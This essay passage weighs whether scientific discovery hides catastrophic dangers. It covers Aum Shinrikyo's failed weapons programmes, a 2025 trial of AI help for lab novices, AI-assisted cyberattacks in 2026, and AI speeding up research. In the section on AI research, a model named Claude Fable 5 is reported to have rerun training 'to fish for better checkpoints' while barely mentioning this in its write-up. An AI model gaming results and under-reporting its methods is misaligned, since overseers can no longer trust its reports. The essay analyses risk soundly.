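Writers remember Castle Bravo and mousepox because the results were surprising. Nobody has taken a random sample of discoveries and counted how many proved more dangerous than experts expected. Nielsen accepts that for every problem like asbestos or leaded petrol there are "thousands of innovations" whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame, but this is an impression rather than a count. Half a dozen alarming cases would imply a much higher rate of dangerous surprises if they came from a hundred important discoveries than if they came from a hundred thousand.

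Some dangerous discoveries may also have gone unreported. Lewis and colleagues write that stories circulated after the mousepox paper about researchers who had obtained a surprising and potentially hazardous result, destroyed their virus stocks and published nothing. Military secrecy probably hides other discoveries. These omissions are unlikely to offset the much larger number of harmless discoveries that nobody writes about, but they make the true rate of dangerous discoveries harder to estimate.

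The hidden-danger belief does not require dangerous discoveries to be common, since one sufficiently bad discovery would be enough. But none of the historical cases was nearly that bad. Leaded petrol and CFCs harmed a great many people, though slowly enough for governments to respond. Only fission led to weapons that might meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and those weapons are expensive and mostly belong to states. The cases show that discoveries can carry large dangers experts did not expect, but they do not show whether any possible discovery would let a small group end civilization.

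In several of the cases, somebody pointed out the danger in advance. Public health experts warned about lead, the mousepox researchers told their reviewers that a lethal virus was possible, and the letter to *Science* described the advantage of mirror life in 1992. CFCs and lithium-7 are the clearest cases of a danger that nobody foresaw, and fission is partly one. People seem to ignore a suspected danger at least as often as they fail to suspect one, which gives some hope that better review of research could help.

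Stories also tend to become neater as they are retold, which adds another bias. The different versions of the mousepox results are one example. Another is the story of the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner that had several fatal accidents in the 1950s. Nielsen originally wrote that its square windows caused the crashes and that rounded ones stopped them. He published a correction after a reader told him this was a myth based on a misreading of the accident report. The makers had in fact strengthened the whole pressurized cabin. This less tidy version still supports his point about learning from accidents.

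### Feared disasters that did not arrive

A fair test must also include dangers that experts overestimated. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution. Other laboratories later obtained samples and found that an existing antitoxin could neutralize it, and that the toxin was less distinctive than the original team had thought. Lewis and colleagues add that secrecy had limited how many groups could work on countermeasures. Szilard may also have overestimated a danger when he projected in 1950 that a few bombs containing cobalt could make the whole world uninhabitable. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, and Nielsen doubts that they would be so destructive.

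The best-known failed prediction comes from *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed many people that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, and the world's population has since more than doubled while food per person has increased. Nielsen credits urbanization, birth control, and better food production and distribution. He draws a general lesson about the "hubris in pessimism", meaning that people easily mistake not knowing a solution for there being none.

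Plant breeders had begun developing high-yield wheat in the 1940s, and farmers in India and Pakistan were planting it before Ehrlich's book appeared, so the book's warning does not deserve credit for the outcome. Earlier worries about hunger had helped that research get funding, so concern did some good even though the forecast was wrong. But fear of overpopulation also did harm by contributing to forced sterilizations in India in the 1970s and to China's one-child policy.

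The year 2000 problem (Y2K) is harder to judge. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent perhaps several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on the day. The danger was real, because programmers had found and fixed actual faults. But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. This suggests that the worst forecasts were exaggerated, although those countries may have depended less on computers or benefited from repairs that software companies made elsewhere.

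The warning about the ozone layer clearly worked. Scientists identified the chemical mechanism, measured the damage and then saw CFC levels fall after governments agreed to phase out production. Acid rain is similar. Nielsen says he only partly understands why people stopped worrying about it, but much of the answer is that North American and European governments made power stations emit far less sulphur.

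When a predicted danger doesn't arrive, that is weak evidence about whether the warning was right until someone finds out why. The most useful comparisons are with places that did not act, as with Y2K, or between measurements from before and after people acted, as with ozone. Neither comparison may ever be possible for mirror bacteria. If everyone heeds the warning and nobody builds one, people in 2060 could call the episode a groundless panic or a disaster averted, and only the indirect experiments with mirror nutrients and mirror molecules would help them decide.

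## Attacks, failed attempts and trials with novices

A dangerous discovery leads to catastrophe only if somebody can use it and does. The record of attacks is therefore evidence about whether access is widening, whether anyone is willing to use such discoveries, and whether attack has an advantage over defence. Very few people have tried to kill enormous numbers of people, so much of the debate is about one Japanese cult.

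### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. At first Asahara taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse. Later he taught that they alone would survive it, and eventually that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed a humiliation in 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes.

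Few groups with such aims have had as many resources as Aum Shinrikyo. According to Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built its own facilities to make them. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Members also bought a military helicopter, as well as land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium. Some of their other ideas were closer to science fiction, such as mirrors several miles wide floating in space.

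On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). A fourteenth victim died in 2020.

The cult's biological attacks had already failed. In 1990 and 1993 its members sprayed many tonnes of material around Tokyo, believing it was deadly, and as far as anyone knows they harmed no one. Members who accidentally breathed it in stayed healthy. One fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but did not become ill. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it even if it had. Asahara decided instead that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

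Most of what researchers know about this programme comes from interviews that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team held with cult members, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). The Japanese police had taken less interest in the programme because it had produced no casualties.

Sceptics can fairly point out that the cult had money, scientific training, several years and a sincere wish to end the world, and that these were not enough. But its members were also careless. They began mass production without evidence that they had anything harmful, and they quickly lost interest in projects. Bleek concludes that bungling caused the cult's troubles as much as the difficulty of the task did, and that a later group might be less inept.

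The cult also kept trying after each failure, and the authorities were slow to stop it. In 1993 neighbours of one of its buildings complained about a foul smell and about a jelly-like substance falling on them. The police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the underground two years later. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, so a group like this does not need thousands of committed killers.

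Nielsen treats Aum as a reason for concern and calls its chemical and biological programmes "especially successful", which is wrong for the biological one. He also quotes a historian's estimate that police found enough sarin to kill more than four million people. Estimates like this divide the quantity of poison by a lethal dose, as if every dose would reach a different victim. The cult's sarin attacks killed about twenty people, and the gap between the two figures shows how much harder it is to deliver a weapon than to have one.

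### How many people have wanted mass death

Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons or anthrax. One was Aum's, and the other was the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a scientist in the government's biodefence programme. Aum wanted to kill as many people as possible but lacked the skill. The sender of the letters was skilled enough but used a method that could reach only a few people.

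Experts have tended to expect more attacks than occurred. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts how, after the 1990s, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Roughly 25 years after Aum was active, no such attack had happened.

Nielsen thinks the wish to bring about an apocalypse is more common than most people assume, but that few who have it are competent. He mentions a long history of people who wanted this, many of them seriously mentally ill, but does not count them. Counting them would be hard, because police seldom publicize plots that collapse early, and someone who dreams of ending the world but has no means of doing it may never come to anyone's attention.

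Another way to estimate willingness is to look at people who can already kill many others at once, such as airline pilots. Investigators concluded that a Mozambican captain in 2013 and a German co-pilot in 2015 had deliberately crashed their aircraft, killing everyone on board. The world had roughly 300,000 airline pilots at the time, so two cases in a decade is about one pilot in 1.5 million per year. That rate is close to the one in a million in the worked example of the hazard formula, and well above the one in ten million that Sotos used.

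The comparison is rough, because two cases are too few for a reliable rate and a suicidal pilot who disregards the passengers may not want to destroy civilization. But airlines screen and supervise their pilots, and nobody would do that for the users of a cheap weapon. The two cases are still good evidence that the rate is not zero, even among trained professionals with a lot to lose.

### The Rees–Pinker bet

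In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400, for charity, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment, and "bioerror" meant an accident with the same effects as an attack. Pinker argued that such an event had never happened, that few people want senseless destruction, and that complicated plots tend to go wrong.

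Covid-19 caused well over a million casualties within the period, so the winner depended on whether the pandemic had begun with a laboratory accident, and scientists could not agree on that. The deadline passed without a settlement. In *Wagering on catastrophe*, published four years after the bet, Rees and Pinker discussed whether it was time to decide a winner. The science writer Matt Ridley, who has argued for a laboratory origin, later wrote that one of them would pay at the end of the year. He expected Rees to pay and thought this would probably be the wrong result.

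If Rees paid, that would show only that nobody had disproved a natural origin for the virus. Proof of a laboratory leak would be strong evidence about accidents in professional research, but not about cults or lone attackers. The bet also covered a short period. If the chance of a disaster like this were 5 per cent a year, there would still be an 81 per cent chance of four years passing without one. Pinker could therefore win such a bet even if the world were dangerous enough to justify Rees's concern.

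### Skills that are hard to write down

Danzig attributed Aum's failure partly to its lack of practice. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said when he presented his findings, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought someone with the right training could make chemical weapons by following a recipe, so he considered them more accessible to terrorists than biological weapons.

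Scholars call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people gain by doing and cannot fully put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded from published papers alone, and that the ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built the laser.

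Two scholars have used the idea to argue that biological weapons are much harder to make than governments tend to assume. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined state programmes as well as Aum's. She argues that even governments with large budgets struggled, because the necessary skill belongs to teams that have worked together for years, and secrecy and bad management stop team members from learning from one another. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel found that the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 depended on techniques the scientists had spent years mastering, although many people had taken it as proof that anyone could now make a virus from public information.

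This is a serious objection to the wider-access belief. If skill passes mainly from person to person, the number of people who can use a published discovery grows much more slowly than the number who can read about it.

But a machine or a company can later do work that people once had to learn to do by hand. Reading a stretch of DNA used to take a trained scientist months. Now a customer with little skill can post a sample to a firm and get the result in days. Firms can partly make up for the lost barrier of skill if they check who is ordering and what they want. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 firms that make DNA to order filled a request for genetic sequences from the 1918 influenza virus (*The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026).

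AI might replace another part of the skill. Amodei compares it to technical support, where a worker can ask what has gone wrong and suggest the next thing to try, which a manual cannot do. He fears that an AI system could do this for weeks with a person of average ability. Whether that is possible depends on what the tacit knowledge consists of. An AI system may be able to supply the experience that nobody bothered to write down, but talking may not help much with the parts that are manual or visual skill.

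Aum made both kinds of mistake, and a third kind as well. A good adviser might have told its members that their material was harmless. It is less clear that an adviser could have made them more patient, or that Asahara would have listened.

### Ability and motive

Amodei's main argument starts from the observation that people able to cause a mass killing have rarely wanted to. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. People who do want to kill strangers are often too disorganized to acquire the skill. The exceptions Amodei names are Ivins, Aum and the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who mailed bombs for years before the FBI caught him. None of them used a contagious disease.

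If AI gave everyone expert ability, ability and motive would no longer be separated. Suppose that one adult in a thousand has the ability and one in a million has the motive. If the two were unrelated, about six of the world's six billion adults would have both. If the motive is ten times rarer among people with the ability, the expected number is less than one. If everyone had the ability, it would be 6,000. So the stronger the link between skill and restraint has been, the more today's safety depends on it, and the more of that safety AI could remove.

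The numbers are invented, and no AI system gives everyone the ability to do something that also takes equipment, money and manual skill. But the starting number is so small that giving the ability to only some people would still be worrying.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen raised, is that a technology may make an attack possible without making it attractive. Disease is likely to infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. A process that takes months may also require more patience than most disturbed individuals have. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it became widely possible.

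He replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers do plan patiently, and that even a very rare motive may turn up once across millions of people and several years. This is the usual form of the willing-user belief, and it is hard to refute. But the urgency of the danger depends heavily on how rare such people are. It would be urgent if one person in ten million had the motive, patience and nerve, while governments might have decades to prepare if the rate were one in ten billion. No one can tell these two rates apart using existing evidence about mass killers.

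### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can more easily test whether AI enables unskilled people to do laboratory work. In most earlier studies, participants planned work on paper, and the few studies that took place in a laboratory were very short or had ten participants or fewer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

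Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and the other 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' filters against dangerous biological questions were switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

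The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so, contrary to what almost everyone had expected.

| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
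| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The models had scored well on written biology tests, but novices using them did not do correspondingly well in the trial. The models helped with step-by-step procedures but often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and novices could not tell that the answers were wrong. Participants who used AI more did no better than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like.

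The AI group did better on some measures. About 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in its favour about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual threshold of 5 per cent. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.6.

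The result for growing cells is also some evidence against the tacit-knowledge objection. Experts had expected this task to be hard without a teacher, because it depends on clean technique and on recognizing by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the novices managed it using only the internet. Nearly all of them failed the other two core tasks, so the objection holds for the process as a whole, but experts misjudged which steps would be the barrier.

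A trial that finds no significant difference may still have missed a real one. So few people finished the core tasks that Hong and colleagues would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some relevant areas. The pooled estimate is compatible with a doubling but makes a tripling unlikely, at least for novices doing the work by hand.

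Averages may also be the wrong measure, because a catastrophe would need only one capable person. Nine completions are too few to show whether AI makes the most capable novices more dangerous. Trained scientists may gain more from AI than novices do, since they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. In that case AI would mainly help people like Ivins, who already have access, and do less to give others access.

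The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, hide, or join the tasks into one continuous process. It was harder in others, because they worked alone, had only eight weeks, and were not allowed to study at home.

The largest uncertainty is whether the result still holds. The models in the trial, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are now well over a year old, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Newer systems designed for biology make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people are getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that chatbots in the summer of 2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. For later models, its most useful lesson may be that test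 scores and expert predictions both overestimated what novices would achieve, which is a reason to repeat the experiment instead of relying on either.

### What has happened in cybersecurity

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how attackers and defenders respond to each other. In computer security, attackers and defenders respond to each other every day, and AI is already changing both attack and defense.

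In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could repair their software. Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and separated two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in a program, and building an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to break in.

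The model was clearly better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and found it roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence that it was better at finding flaws was mixed. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws reported in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so people were also searching much harder than before, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

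The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is what the later, safer stage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would look like, with so few flaws left that even a much better search finds little. Most software has been checked far less thoroughly.

For several months defenders seemed to be ahead. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. It also reported a warning from Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who still expected AI to favour attackers for the time being. An attacker can let an AI agent try things freely because they lose little if an attempt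 fails, but a defender who gives an agent the same freedom risks shutting down the systems it is meant to protect.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were now combining software originally built for testing an organization's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The resulting tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the extra work has overwhelmed some security firms, though others disagree.

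According to the same NCSC report, none of the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting was new, and a typical attacker could already get every ability the tools provided. The attacks are noisy, so they are easy to detect, though later tools may be stealthier. Organizations could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen by following established good practice.

That last finding partly contradicts and partly supports the attack-advantage belief. Contrary to the belief, effective defences existed before the attacks did. But many organizations had not adopted them, and AI has shortened the time organizations can safely go without them. A forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. In practice, attackers can have the advantage even where defence is cheap and well understood, if enough people neglect it.

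The NCSC's assessment may also soon be out of date. According to Quinn, the UK's AI Security Institute could not tell in the spring whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. By 1 December two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and the NCSC was advising organizations to expose less of their systems to the internet.

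Cheaper tools have not yet made small groups the main danger to essential services. In the year to May 2026, the NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting the UK's critical infrastructure and the organizations that support it. It believed states were behind about 75 per cent of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Those figures mostly predate the autumn's rise, but they suggest that money and organization still matter a great deal even where the tools are already cheap and the information is free.

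### From software to biology

An AI system can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, because every step takes place on a computer. If an attempt fails, it can detect the failure within seconds and try again. A biological attacker has to work with living material and wait days or weeks for a result, and may not understand what went wrong, as Aum's members did not. So the sudden rise in cyberattacks in 2026 is a poor guide to how quickly AI will widen access to biological weapons. The difference between the two will narrow if automated laboratories take over more of the physical work.

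Defenders can respond faster in computing than in biology. Once programmers have written a fix, they can copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost, sometimes within hours. The first Covid-19 vaccines were very quick by medical standards, but approval still came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Health workers then had to vaccinate billions of people, and the disease spread by itself while people organized each part of this response. Because of this difference in speed, Amodei expects defence to have a better chance of keeping up with attacks in computing than in biology.

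The gap between having a defence and using it probably exists for pandemics as well as for cyberattacks. Good ventilation, protective equipment and vaccine stocks work against many diseases, roughly as basic security practice works against many kinds of hacker. Organizations that leave known software flaws unrepaired despite daily attacks may find it even harder to keep paying for protection against a pandemic that might not come for decades.

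Cyberattacks are least informative about how many people would be willing to use a technology for mass killing. Most attackers want money, secrets or a military advantage, and the NCSC considers it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change those goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). A criminal who locks a hospital's files for ransom needs the hospital to survive long enough to pay. The number of people who learn to break into computers with AI is therefore very weak evidence of how many would release a disease that could kill their own families.

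## Whether AI speeds up dangerous discovery

The attackers of autumn 2026 used AI mostly to exploit known weaknesses. The belief in hidden dangers concerns technologies that nobody suspects yet, and AI makes that belief more urgent only if AI speeds up discovery. Nielsen would leave the wider worry to later generations if artificial superintelligence (ASI) were not a prospect. He doubts that societies could keep coping if AI uncovered new threats ten or a hundred times faster. In February 2026 he saw only "very early signs" of such an acceleration.

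### Three barriers to discovery

In notes written in 2023, Nielsen describes three barriers that could hold up even a superintelligent scientist. The first is intellectual, since the right idea may be hard to find. Many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. For example, anyone can check whether a round trip through 20 cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, but there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible trips to search. A computer that tried every trip would have to be about 200,000 times faster to handle 24 cities in the same time. A better method helps far more than a faster computer, but for some problems there may be no method good enough.

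The second barrier is resources. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson were very clever, but they still needed an enormous particle accelerator. Their cleverness gave them better detectors, which probably saved some money.

The third barrier is the need for experiment. Someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power might work out that a molecule like DNA was possible, but they could not deduce that human bodies use it without looking, because that depends on accidents of evolution. Medicine, psychology, astrophysics and climate science are full of facts that, like this one, could have been otherwise.

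By the same reasoning, thought alone should achieve the most where people already have an accurate theory that includes the relevant facts. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, went unnoticed in known mathematics until the 1970s. Physicists have had the basic equation for water molecules since the 1920s, but as far as Nielsen knew in 2023, nobody had derived from it the equations for how water flows. He expects that existing theories contain many unnoticed phenomena and that an ASI would find them.

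If he is right, AI should speed up mathematics first, then computing and the parts of physics and chemistry with reliable theories, and medicine last. The evidence from 2026 can test that order.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Mathematicians do not have to wait for experiments, and a computer program can check a finished proof. AI should therefore face the fewest obstacles in mathematics, and in November 2026 it produced major results there within weeks of one another.

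Early that month the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture limits the advantage a quantum computer can have over an ordinary one on problems whose data have no special structure. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's system found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through and understood the proof.

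On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited an AI model with all the main ideas and described their own part as checking, simplifying and explaining.

A day later OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n<sup>2.25</sup> steps. The best exponent people had found was about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

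These results are strong evidence that AI has lowered the intellectual barrier in mathematics, because capable people had tried for years to solve the same problems. They are much weaker evidence that AI speeds up dangerous discovery. For tables a million numbers wide, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 would cut the work by a factor of about five, and the overhead of such methods is often large enough to cancel this gain. Most theorems are even further from practical use. The main exception is cryptography, since a fast way to break common forms of encryption could do great harm as soon as someone published it, without any laboratory or factory.

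### AI research on AI

AI research comes somewhere between mathematics and medicine. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but the largest ones are extremely expensive. It also affects the pace of other research more than other fields do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and the research produces more capable AI. The institute warns that this could lead to AI systems useful for cyberattacks or biological misuse sooner, and faster than people can assess them and test safeguards. It says progress could also slow down.

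Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI cuts the time needed to develop the next one by a fifth, but each generation is a quarter harder to develop than the last. The two effects cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and progress continues at a steady pace. Progress would accelerate if AI helped slightly more and slow down if it helped slightly less, and nobody has measured either effect well.

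OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures from inside a company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in March its agents completed, without human help, 23 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that in October they completed 46 per cent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of writing code that runs finished models for users.

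A doubling in seven months is fast, though part of it may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over to AI. The help is also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users' bills reach $23,000 a day.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether AI models could have a good idea and make it work, rather than just complete a task that a person had already defined. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique and gave each model 3,000 hours on specialized chips. It compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes.

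Sol's method produced 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after allowing for slower training. It also seems to have been copied from earlier methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which would eventually make a useless method look better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper still could not match its results, so the difficulty was in carrying out the idea as well as in having it.

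The comparison holds AI models to a somewhat unfair standard, because Epoch AI chose a technique that had worked, and many human teams with the same budget would also have found nothing. It is also an early result from one task. Owen and Bye describe progress as "exceptionally fast" and expect that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. The test is still better evidence than a list of successes, because the researchers set the task in advance and reported the failures.

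*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, and reviewers' decisions depend partly on luck, so this result shows that the system can produce a passable paper but not that it can make an important discovery.

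METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, warns that it is hard to compare AI's contributions with human effort and that people mostly report the successes. Researchers could instead measure whether AI systems are improving faster than before. But part of any improvement comes from human researchers and extra computing power, and nobody can measure the improvement until the better system exists. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), based on a July 2025 workshop, found that experts disagreed about how far AI research could be automated. The newer figures rule out the view that AI would contribute almost nothing, but are compatible with most other views.

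### Laboratory science

If experiment is a real barrier, AI should have less effect in laboratories. The evidence there is thinner, and some of the best-known claims have not held up. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The robots had mixed and heated the ingredients quickly, but the software had misidentified the products.

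Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the trial results of drugs that companies had found with the help of AI. In the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90 per cent succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works in patients, about 40 per cent succeeded, which is roughly normal. The samples are small, particularly for the second phase. But the results fit Nielsen's account, because chemists understand fairly well what makes a molecule safe to take, whereas nobody can calculate whether blocking a particular protein will help people with a particular disease.

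More recent examples mostly come from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI published a set of scientific case studies using GPT-5 and described them as curated illustrations, not a systematic sample. In the 2025 trial with novices, AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the core laboratory tasks.

Protein structure is an important partial exception. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, while finding the shape used to take months or years of laboratory work. It could do this because experimenters had already measured the shapes of well over 100,000 proteins and made them public. So data from many past experiments can replace new ones, and AI may find a great deal more in existing data. Fields without such data still need new experiments.

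This is mildly reassuring about engineered diseases, which many people consider the most urgent danger, because biology should be among the last fields that AI speeds up. Nielsen has found biologists sharply divided over whether AI will ever design viruses to order. But the need for experiments may not slow harmful and helpful work equally. A new medicine takes years to test largely because it must help patients without injuring them, and someone who wants to cause injury does not have to meet that standard. However, that person cannot test openly. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed Tokyo for years without learning that its material was harmless. It is hard to say whether the lower standard helps such a person more than the need for secrecy hinders them.

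### The bottleneck objection

Many scientists are sceptical that intelligence alone could transform their fields, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose a discovery takes ten years, four of thinking and six of experiments. If AI reduced the thinking to nothing, the discovery would still take six years, so progress would be less than twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would also have to cut the experiments to one year. Similarly, a system that did 90 per cent of a job instantly could speed up the whole job at most tenfold, because the remaining 10 per cent would take as long as before. Checking AI's work may be part of that remainder, as it was for Owen and Bye.

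*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a further source of delay. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy at a similar pace, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that much useful knowledge comes only from trying things in the real world, and that ethical limits restrict how fast anyone can do this when the experiments involve people.

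Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified the argument. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect much faster change, they agreed that a strong form of artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. The two groups still disagree about how likely that is. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is therefore more a prediction about the kind of AI people will have than an argument against Nielsen's claim about what an ASI could do.

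Nielsen accepts that even a large number of superhumanly intelligent AI researchers might help surprisingly little if science needs facts that take a long time to observe, and that some people who predict a dramatic acceleration have little experience of research. But he replies that robots could gather data faster and on a larger scale than people do, so an ASI would remove many of today's bottlenecks, though new ones would then appear. This is plausible when experiments are slow because laboratories are short of staff or researchers choose the wrong ones, but less so when they are slow by nature. For example, researchers testing whether a treatment extends human life have to wait for people to grow old.

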